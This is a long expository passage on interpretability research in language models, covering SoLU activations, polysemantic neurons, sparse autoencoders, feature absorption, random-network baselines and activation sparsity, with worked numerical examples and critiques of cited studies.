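The researchers next tested whether the neurons had become easier to understand. An evaluator saw about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly, with the tokens shaded by activation, and spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. The evaluators had co-written the paper, but they did not know which model each neuron came from.

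Researchers judged 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model for interpretability at each of five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. In the four smaller sizes, they found about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons. At 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent.

With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 percentage points if the neurons are independent samples. A 25-point gain at four sizes is very unlikely to be chance, but the gain at 64 layers amounts to about five neurons and could easily be chance. The drop from 25 points to 9 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the benefit shrinks in large models. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models may have more sophisticated neurons, whose meaning is harder to spot in two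 minutes, or that something about training deep models weakens the effect, but they could not tell which.

The evaluators also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model's result was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The estimate is rough because the sample was so small, but some of the improvement may not come from the softmax.

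One of the three evaluators found a bigger effect than the other two, roughly 20 against 60 per cent instead of 40 against 60. In later discussions, this evaluator turned out to have been less willing to ignore weak activations. A stricter standard might therefore reveal a larger benefit. The difference might also come from the shading in the passages, because SoLU pushes weak activations so close to zero that they would be hard to see.

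Some of the neurons look convincing. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output directly raises or lowers the probabilities of particular next tokens, so researchers can check their interpretation of a neuron without relying on the passages where it fires. One neuron seemed to fire on base64, which encodes data as random-looking strings of letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. In larger models, separate neurons in the early layers fired on the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and a neuron in the middle layers fired on numbers only when they counted people. Before SoLU, the researchers had tried hard to interpret early MLP layers and made almost no progress.

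OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* offers a little outside support for the idea that the choice of activation function matters. It reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automatically written neuron explanations. The higher scores could mean that the neurons had fewer meanings, or only that their strong activations were clearer.

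### How LayerNorm restores suppressed activations

Multiplying every entry of a vector by the same positive number doesn't change LayerNorm's output, because the vector's mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor. So if SoLU shrinks a vector, LayerNorm returns it to full size.

Suppose a layer of four neurons represents two features. Feature A gives neuron 1 an input of 4, and feature B gives neurons 1 and 2 an input of 1 each. The table leaves out the learned scale and offset that LayerNorm usually applies at the end.

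| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| A and B | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

When B is active alone, SoLU cuts the activations of its two neurons from 1 to 0.37, and LayerNorm brings them back to 1. Neuron 1 responds to both A and B, so it is polysemantic. Its activation for B is 10 per cent of its activation for A before LayerNorm and 58 per cent after. The rest of the network receives the values after LayerNorm, but the evaluators in the blinded study saw the values before it.

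When both features are active, the output is almost the same as for A alone, so the network loses B. This does little harm if A and B rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two such tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features that span several neurons have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active.

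LayerNorm also cancels the competition that was supposed to be the point of SoLU. The softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same sum, and dividing a whole vector by one number makes no difference to LayerNorm:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

The model's output is the same as if each neuron applied x · eˣ to its own input and affected the others only through LayerNorm. Because eˣ grows so fast, it still amplifies strong inputs relative to weak ones. But the sum in the softmax varies from token to token, so it can change which passages appear to activate a neuron most strongly without changing the model's output. An evaluator who ranked passages by x · eˣ instead could see different ones for the same neuron in the same model.

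### Evidence that superposition survived

To check whether this was happening in their trained models, Elhage and colleagues collected passages at many levels of neuron activation, measured before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more of the passages collected after LayerNorm did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning, especially where the neuron fired weakly.

One of the researchers then examined a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", mainly in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated passages after LayerNorm than before it. He was not blinded, and one neuron is a small sample. The researchers said they believed the result anyway because the effect was so striking, and there is also a good algebraic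 reason to expect it.

The performance results are consistent with this too. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed features that span several neurons, and it recovered once LayerNorm could rescale them. Elhage and colleagues regarded this as the first real evidence, though only circumstantial, for the superposition hypothesis over its alternatives. I think "circumstantial" is right, since LayerNorm may also have helped as they first intended, by fixing the scale of the activations.

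Barez and colleagues took much the same view in 2026. They credit SoLU with more monosemantic neurons, but say its main limitation is that LayerNorm moves the superposition elsewhere. They argue for constraining the weights of the whole network instead, because a constraint on one part may leave the incentive to compress features intact.

Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more neurons than before. That is a fair judgement for exploratory work, but a poor basis for claiming that a model lacks some feature. The features in the weak activations matter to the loss and are arguably harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could easily think they had seen every feature.

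### Judging neurons by their strongest examples

The blinded study could not have detected this problem, because its evaluators saw only passages on which a neuron fired strongly. In the four-neuron example, the strongest activations of neuron 1 all come from inputs that contain A, so an evaluator would call it an A neuron. The evaluators also saw few passages where a neuron did not fire, so a neuron that seemed to respond to music might have responded to only some mentions of it.

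Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers optimise for clean strong activations. They now think the measure is probably a bad guide for designing monosemantic models. A design can raise the score by moving a neuron's other meanings into its weak activations, and SoLU is almost designed to do that.

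The gap between strong and weak activations also exists in ordinary models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with the units of transcoders, which are separate sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. The test treats a unit as monosemantic if the passages that activate it are easy to tell apart from those that activate other units. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder units. They did noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations, so a comparison based only on top examples would have missed most of the difference.

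Weak activations are less specific, even for units that researchers consider monosemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a unit for Arabic script in a sparse autoencoder. Arabic script made up 98 per cent of the tokens on which the unit fired most strongly, but 25 per cent of those on which it barely fired. That is still a strong association, since only 0.13 per cent of all tokens were in Arabic script. Weak activations affect the output less in a one-layer model like theirs, so a few stray ones need not matter much. They matter more with SoLU, because LayerNorm can enlarge them before the next layer receives them.

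### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If superposition survives in weak activations, an obvious response is to set those activations to exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, spent a long time on this approach. They had expected it to produce monosemantic models that would be useful for research despite a much higher loss, but they concluded that it was more fundamentally unworkable.

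Bricken and colleagues tried several ways of making activations sparse during training, and went as far as training models with one-hot activations, where only one neuron is non-zero at a time. This removed superposition, since no weak activations remained and no other neurons could interfere, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The researchers describe these runs briefly and without measurements, so their argument depends mostly on their explanation of the result.

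The explanation is that a neuron can represent several features without distinguishing them. Two features that share a one-hot neuron have the same direction, so later layers can't use that neuron to distinguish them. This isn't superposition under the stricter definition of Shi and colleagues, which requires that a decoder can recover each feature, but it can still lower the loss.

Bricken and colleagues use an example with four features, A to D, and one neuron that either fires or doesn't. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. The losses below hold if all four features are equally common.

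- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty. The rest of the time it has to divide its guess among three tokens. The mean loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.
- If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The mean loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The polysemantic neuron wins, although it never identifies a single feature.

The difference can be much larger when the model's default prediction is poor. Suppose two equally common contexts, A and B, each with its own next token, make up so little of the training text that other text determines what the model predicts when the neuron is inactive. If that default is a uniform guess over 1,000 tokens, the loss in either context is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats.

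| Neurons | Loss in context A | Loss in context B | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fires on A | 0 | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| One, fires on both | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two, one for each context | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single neuron gives a much lower mean loss when it serves both contexts badly than when it serves one perfectly. Serving both is still better when one context is much rarer than the other. If B accounts for 1 per cent of the pair's occurrences, the mean loss is 0.069 nats when the neuron serves only A, and 0.056 when it serves both and the model divides its prediction 99 to 1. Serving only A is better only when B accounts for fewer than about 1 in 370 occurrences.

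The last row of the table shows that the example depends on neurons being scarce. A second neuron removes the ambiguity, and the monosemantic solution then has the lower loss. One-hot activations make neurons about as scarce as they can be, since a layer of 1,000 neurons can distinguish only about 1,000 contexts. If two neurons can fire at once, there are 499,500 possible pairs. A neuron for French and a neuron for quotations, each with a single meaning, could then together identify a French quotation.

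Allowing more active neurons doesn't guarantee such a tidy division, however. With a second neuron in the four-feature example, one neuron could fire only on A and the other only on B. The model still can't distinguish C from D, which occur half of the time, so the mean loss is 0.35 nats. If one neuron instead fires on A and B and the other on A and C, both are polysemantic, but each feature produces a different pattern and the loss can approach zero. With a third neuron, the monosemantic solution can do equally well, because A, B and C can each have their own neuron, and D is identified when none of them fires.

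The type of loss matters as well. Suppose the model has to output (1, 0) in context A and (0, 1) in context B, and training minimises the squared error. If the contexts are equally common, a monosemantic neuron that fires only in A gives an error of 0 in A and 1 in B, for a mean of 0.5. A neuron that fires in both contexts outputs (0.5, 0.5), which gives an error of 0.5 in each and the same mean. If A is more common, the monosemantic neuron is better. With a 60 to 40 split, its mean error is 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the shared neuron, whose best output is then (0.6, 0.4).

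Squared error limits the loss from ignoring a context, whereas the cross-entropy loss is 6.91 nats when a model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand. This may partly explain why Jermyn and colleagues, who trained their toy networks on squared error, got monosemantic neurons with so little increase in loss. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, so the toy result may not carry over to them.

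Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. Their argument gives good reason to expect some shared neurons wherever a model has more useful contexts than neurons, but it doesn't predict how many there will be in a wide layer with several neurons active at once. Korznikov and colleagues later trained a small model with eight of 8,192 neurons active per layer, and its neurons scored 0.866 for auto-interpretability, against 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same loss. Bricken and colleagues had by then moved to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error and so avoid the incentive that cross-entropy creates.

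## Sparse autoencoders trained on finished models

Training a language model on cross-entropy may favor neurons shared by several features, even when activations are very sparse. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this problem by leaving the trained model unchanged. Researchers record the model's activation vectors on a large amount of text. They then train a second network, the SAE, to express each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, where each direction ideally represents one feature.

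### From a dense vector to a sparse code

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector c, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version in which both parts share one matrix M:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

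x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one code unit. The encoder takes the inner product of x with every row, adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's direction by the unit's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, and the constant α sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a sparse code. The rows of M always have length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match.

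In the earlier example, three features have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), at 120 degrees to each other. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 0.8, the activation vector is (−0.4, 0.69), and both of its entries are non-zero. An SAE that has learned the three directions gets the readings −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, and sets the negative ones to zero. The resulting code, (0, 0.8, 0), has one non-zero entry, which shows which feature is active, and the decoder uses this code to reconstruct the original vector exactly.

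If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The correct features are active in the code, but at half their strength, because their negative overlap lowers both readings. The SAE's encoder is therefore subject to the same interference as the model's own layers.

Without sparsity, the problem has no unique answer, because a long code can rebuild a shorter vector in infinitely many ways. Even with sparsity, finding the best code for a given vector is computationally hard. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before settling on SAEs, partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself can't access. An SAE is a weaker method, with an encoder built much like an MLP layer.

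### How L1, TopK and JumpReLU set the number of active units

TopK sets L0 directly, while an L1 penalty controls it only through α. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) mostly use two newer variants that they consider state of the art.

BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. With K = 50 and a batch of 500, it keeps 25,000 activations in total, so one input can use 20 units and another 90. JumpReLU gives each unit a threshold τ. If the unit's input is above τ, the unit returns it unchanged, and otherwise it returns zero. A coefficient in the loss controls how sparse the code is.

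JumpReLU avoids one of the trade-offs in the earlier example of two directions at 60 degrees. There, a ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removed the false reading but halved the correct one. A JumpReLU with the same threshold keeps the correct reading at 1 and changes the false one from 0.5 to 0. It does not correct the readings of 1.5 that occur when both features are active.

| Method | What the designer sets | Active units per input | Effect on surviving activations |
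|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Penalty coefficient | Varies | Shrinks them |
| TopK | K | K at most | None |
| BatchTopK | Average K | Varies | None |
| JumpReLU | Sparsity coefficient | Varies | None |

### The first results on language models

Two groups published SAE results for language models within weeks of each other in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the auto-interpretability scores of 150 SAE units with those of single coordinates, random directions, and components found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The SAE units scored much higher in the early layers of the residual stream. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage.

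Scores in this test vary a lot around the average. For the first five units in one SAE, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged about 0.31, but ranged from −0.11, for a description about actions performed by a subject or object, to 0.57, for one about the number 5.

In a second, causal test, the researchers had Pythia-410M complete sentences in which one named person gives something to another. They changed the recipient's name, recorded how the code changed, and copied those changes into the code for the original sentence one unit at a time. Bringing the model's predictions close to those for the new name took fewer edits with SAE units than with PCA components. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty (α = 0) did not have this advantage.

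Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors, concentrating on one SAE with 4,096 units. They found many units that had a specific meaning and a matching effect on the output but did not correspond to any single neuron. Some units stopped firing during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to fit inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

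### What an SAE leaves unchanged

An SAE splits each activation vector into a part that it explains and an error:

x = x̂ + e

In ordinary use, the model's next layer still reads x, not the SAE's reconstruction x̂, so all the overlaps between the model's features remain. Feeding the model x̂ instead would not remove them. A perfect reconstruction would equal x and leave the output unchanged, while an imperfect one would add reconstruction error to the existing interference.

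The SAE affects the computation in a useful way only when someone edits the code. Changing the activation of unit *j* by an amount δ, and keeping everything else, gives

x′ = x + δwⱼ

Suppose two features have directions 60 degrees apart and are both active at strength 1. A later layer that reads feature 1 along feature 1's direction gets 1.5 instead of the correct value of 1. Setting the autoencoder's unit for feature 2 to zero corrects the reading, but it also deletes feature 2 from the model. Doubling that unit raises the reading to 2. An edit to the sparse code is decoded back into the same space, where feature directions overlap, so it disturbs other features in proportion to their overlap with the edited one.

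This leaves open whether the SAE's units correspond to the model's features and how much the overlaps matter inside the model.

### Concept separability in SAEs and in the base model

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE units with the coordinates of the original model. It uses labelled text, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business and science. For each unit, it measures how much the distribution of activations differs between labels, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical for every label and 1 if they do not overlap. The average over all units is the layer's separability score.

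The table shows the scores for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The datasets cover parts of speech, news topics, emotions, encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) and types of named entity.

| Representation | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 units, L0 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
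| SAE, 16,000 units, L0 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 units, L0 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65,000 units, L0 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

Every SAE scored above the base model, and the same was true for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But some units were still shared across parts of speech. The researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech and counted how many appeared on all four lists. The overlap fell from about 38 per cent in the base model to about 18 per cent in the smaller SAE.

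The comparison probably overstates the SAEs' advantage. The base model's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be meaningful. The score is also 1 for any unit whose activations all belong to one label. A sparser code leaves each unit with fewer activations, so more units should score 1 even if their meanings stay the same.

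The researchers then tried to use the code to erase one concept while preserving the others. Their method, attenuation via posterior probabilities, estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation in proportion. They scored each edit by the drop in accuracy on the target minus the average drop on the other concepts. The SAEs beat the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons.

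The SAEs had no such advantage under the cruder method of switching off the units most active for a concept, and were ahead in only 19 of 40 cases. For parts of speech, this method removed the target class but damaged the other classes just as much, so the score was zero. Evidently, units can have well-separated activations and still carry information about several concepts.

Sparser codes were always more separable at the same width but did not always allow better edits. With the attenuation method, the SAE with more active units had the higher accuracy score in seven of the ten equal-width comparisons. For parts of speech at the smaller width, for example, the score was 0.382 at an L0 of 285 and 0.216 at an L0 of 116.

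In an earlier preprint of the study, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) reported that separability could fall if the code became too sparse. The score dropped by 18 per cent on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, when L0 went from 116 to 55. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, it dropped by 11.5 per cent when L0 went from 48 to 15. There was a smaller drop on the news dataset, so the effect was not confined to sentiment. The published version omits both review datasets and the claim that too much sparsity can reduce separability, and the lowest L0 in its main comparison is 93. The drops may therefore come from sparsity levels that the published version didn't test.

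### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is a more specific reason to doubt that the sparsest code is the most faithful one. It can occur when one feature implies another. For example, the word "snake" starts with S, so an SAE with separate units for "snake" and for words starting with S would have to activate both whenever "snake" appears. It can use one fewer active unit if the "snake" unit also represents the starting S and the general S unit stays off for that word.

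Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along the first axis and "snake" along the second, each at strength 1.

| Input | Activation vector | Code with one unit per feature | Code after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "snake" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

After absorption, unit 2 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so it can rebuild the vector for "snake" alone. Unit 1 computes the first entry minus the second, so it is inactive on "snake". Both codes reconstruct both inputs perfectly, but absorption lowers L0 on "snake" from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The training loss is therefore lower for the less accurate description.

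Unit 1 still looks like a clean detector of words starting with S because it fires only on those words. But using it to find all such words would miss "snake", and switching it off would not remove the property from "snake". The unit's top examples won't reveal this gap, since they show only where it fires. The SAE has also introduced an overlap of 0.71 between two units, although the model's own directions for the two features are at right angles.

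### Mixed features when L0 is wrong

Absorption occurs only when one feature implies another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that much weaker correlations cause a similar problem if L0 is lower than the number of features that are really active.

For example, suppose feature B occurs in 60 per cent of the inputs that contain feature A and in 20 per cent of the others, always at strength 1. If the sparsity limit leaves no room to activate B's unit, the SAE can still minimise the expected squared error by reconstructing B at its average strength, which is 0.2 when A is absent and 0.6 when A is present. A constant offset in the decoder can supply the 0.2, and A's unit can supply the remaining 0.4 by tilting its direction towards B. On inputs with A, the tilt reduces the expected squared error in B from 0.40 to 0.24. If B were less common with A than without it, A's unit would tilt away from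 B, and if the two were independent, it would not tilt at all.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in SAEs trained on invented features. In their smallest experiment, five features each occurred in 40 per cent of inputs, so two were active on average, and one was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the units for the other four features each took on a component of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

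A larger experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 active. At an L0 of 5, every unit mixed several features. At an L0 of 18, some units were wrong but many were correct. The mixed SAE at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct SAE would look worse than the mixed one.

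In these experiments all the feature directions were at right angles, so there was no superposition and the overlap between the SAE's units came entirely from the SAE. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training did not fully repair the damage, but lowering it from too high a value worked.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it indirectly from the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. This average should rise when units share components of the same features. In the toy model, it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 units trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few code units to solve more than 100 labelled tasks also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

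The estimate of 200 is rough. For one Gemma layer, the average was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. A single L0 may not suit every unit. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, plausibly because each unit has its own threshold. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs also settled near the correct L0 for a wide range of sparsity coefficients.

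Fereidouni and colleagues found that separability in the same Gemma model kept improving as L0 fell to 93, which seems to conflict with the erasure results. They studied different layers and also used a different measure. Separability depends only on when a unit fires, so a unit that fires on a single label gets a perfect score even if the direction it adds to the reconstruction contains pieces of ten correlated features. The sparser SAE could therefore score better on separability but be worse for editing, which would fit the erasure results.

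### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE recovers features that a model has learned, it should do worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active units on several versions of each model:

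- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training, before it had seen any text
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings kept
- a control that fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice

A language model then described 100 units from each SAE and took the fuzzing test. The control scored near chance. Scores for the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored lower in the smallest. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference for their one-layer transformer, so the measure can be informative, but it seems to become less so as models grow.

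A random network probably scores well because it preserves the identity of the token. The word "serendipitous" starts from the same vector each time, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. An SAE can then dedicate a unit to the word, and such a unit is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation when they measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

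The trained models' SAEs therefore contained something that the random models' SAEs lacked, and Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. But they object to using an average auto-interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found learned features.

### Steering with unrelated features

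In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked at interference in ordinary language models more directly. They searched published SAEs for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small to find pairs of units with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. They call the cosine between two such directions the interference scale, although it depends only on the weights and so measures overlap rather than interference. If overlap affects the model's output, pushing the activations along one direction should also make the model produce words associated with the other.

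For 180 target units in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small, the researchers steered along partners from five ranges of overlap, from below 0.1 to above 0.4. They measured how far the predicted next tokens moved towards those that most strongly activate the target. Greater overlap gave a larger shift, even after they controlled for similarity in meaning between the two descriptions. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

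The experiment shows that overlaps can change a model's output, but it is hard to say how much of the effect is interference between the model's own features. The overlaps are between SAE directions, and SAEs with too low an L0 create overlaps of their own. Some pairs may also be related in ways their descriptions miss. Gong and colleagues asked language models to annotate 459,229 overlapping pairs found in both networks, and at least one annotator marked a plausible association in 27.7 per cent of them. In a smaller test, a model picked the high-overlap pair as the more related of two in 64.3 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

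The researchers also steered along gradients, the changes in a layer's activations that would most affect a given token. This had roughly ten times the effect, but the effect no longer depended much on overlap, and steering with the target's own gradient worked less well than steering with an unrelated one. These large effects are therefore weak evidence about interference.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the patterns carry over to larger models by putting short pieces of text in front of a prompt. These came from passages that strongly activate an unrelated but overlapping unit in the small models. The table gives the percentage of attempts that moved words of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens.

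| Target | Larger model | High-overlap text | Low-overlap text | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
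| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

High-overlap text beat random text in all nine rows, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But the gains ranged from 0.2 to 6 percentage points, and in two rows low-overlap text did better than high-overlap text. Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. Gong and colleagues describe the patterns as transferring reliably, which seems too strong for the prompt results. The models do seem to share some structure, since purely accidental overlaps in two small models should not predict anything about a third.

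### Do models correct interference themselves?

Steering changes a model's activations much more than interference normally does. A model might well tolerate the small false readings that occur in ordinary text, and Hänni and colleagues' theoretical work gives a reason to expect this. Layers that compute with overlapping features have to correct errors before they accumulate, so the network must respond more to a genuine feature than to a similar amount of noise spread over many features.

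*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this prediction. The researchers rotate a vector in an early layer's residual stream towards some direction and measure how much the activations near the end of the network change. Small rotations have almost no effect, but beyond a certain angle the change grows quickly. The researchers record the angle at which the change passes a fixed threshold. They repeat this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

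If the model responds only to the overall size of a disturbance, an even mixture should cross the threshold at the same distance as either direction alone. If it responds specially to the individual directions, the mixture should have to go further. The researchers summarise the result with an exponent p. Let a and b be the components of the disturbance along the two directions, each divided by the distance at which that direction alone crosses the threshold. The mixture then crosses it when

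|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

At p = 2 this is a circle, and all directions are equivalent. If the model corrects errors along features, p should be above 2. As p grows, the circle bulges towards a square, where each direction has an independent threshold.

The main candidates for features were 33 directions built from matched prompts, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in gender or in language. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions had a mean exponent of 2.42. The mean was 2.28 for the most active SAE units and 2.21 for directions found by searching for a large effect on later layers. Random directions, PCA directions and differences between unrelated activations all had means of 2.03 to 2.05. The result for matched prompts held in five other models. The exponent fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidates.

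The SAE result suggests that the model itself responds differently to at least the most active SAE directions than to random ones. Auto-interpretability scores can't provide this kind of evidence.

The effect is small, however. By the equation, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a single direction. At p = 2.42 this is about 6 per cent further, whereas it would be 41 per cent further if the thresholds were fully independent. The real effect could be larger, because the candidates are probably imperfect copies of the model's real features, which would bias p towards 2. In a toy network with known features, the exponent fell as the test directions moved away from the true ones.

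The insensitivity to small rotations might also reflect a general robustness unrelated to superposition, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones. Preliminary searches for features based on a high exponent found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. The method needs directions that are nearly at right angles, so the pairs of matched-prompt directions had overlaps below 0.1. The experiment therefore suggests that models suppress some diffuse noise, but it does not measure how much interference remains between features that overlap strongly.

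## Expert layers and models made sparse for speed

A sparse autoencoder leaves a model's own activations dense. Engineers have a separate reason to make them sparse, which is to run the model faster. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to its layer's output, so the hardware can skip that neuron's column of W₂. If a quick test predicts which neurons will be zero, the hardware can skip their rows of W₁ too. Any effect on interference is a by-product, but it is worth checking for because these models are far larger than the toy networks.

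### Why ReLU layers end up mostly zero

Sparse activations can appear without anyone training for them. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the active neurons in Google's T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons. About half were active at the start of training, as expected with random weights. By the end, the average was 2.7 per cent, with individual layers between 1.1 and 12 per cent. The other neurons still fired on some tokens. In the first layer, 99 per cent of neurons fired on more than 1 per cent of tokens, although the vast majority fired on fewer than 10 per cent.

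Li and colleagues trace this to the first steps of training. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron *i*, vᵢ its output direction and y the target. If the loss is half the squared distance between the layer's output and y, its slope with respect to aᵢ is

∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y

The sum in the middle is interference from the other neurons. At the start, the output directions are random, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent tends to lower all their activations. This reduces the loss because a neuron with a random output direction mostly adds noise. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, but both proofs cover only the start of training.

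On this account, sparse activations need not reflect sparse features in the data. Li and colleagues trained one image model on pictures of random noise and another on real pictures with random labels. In both models, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active.

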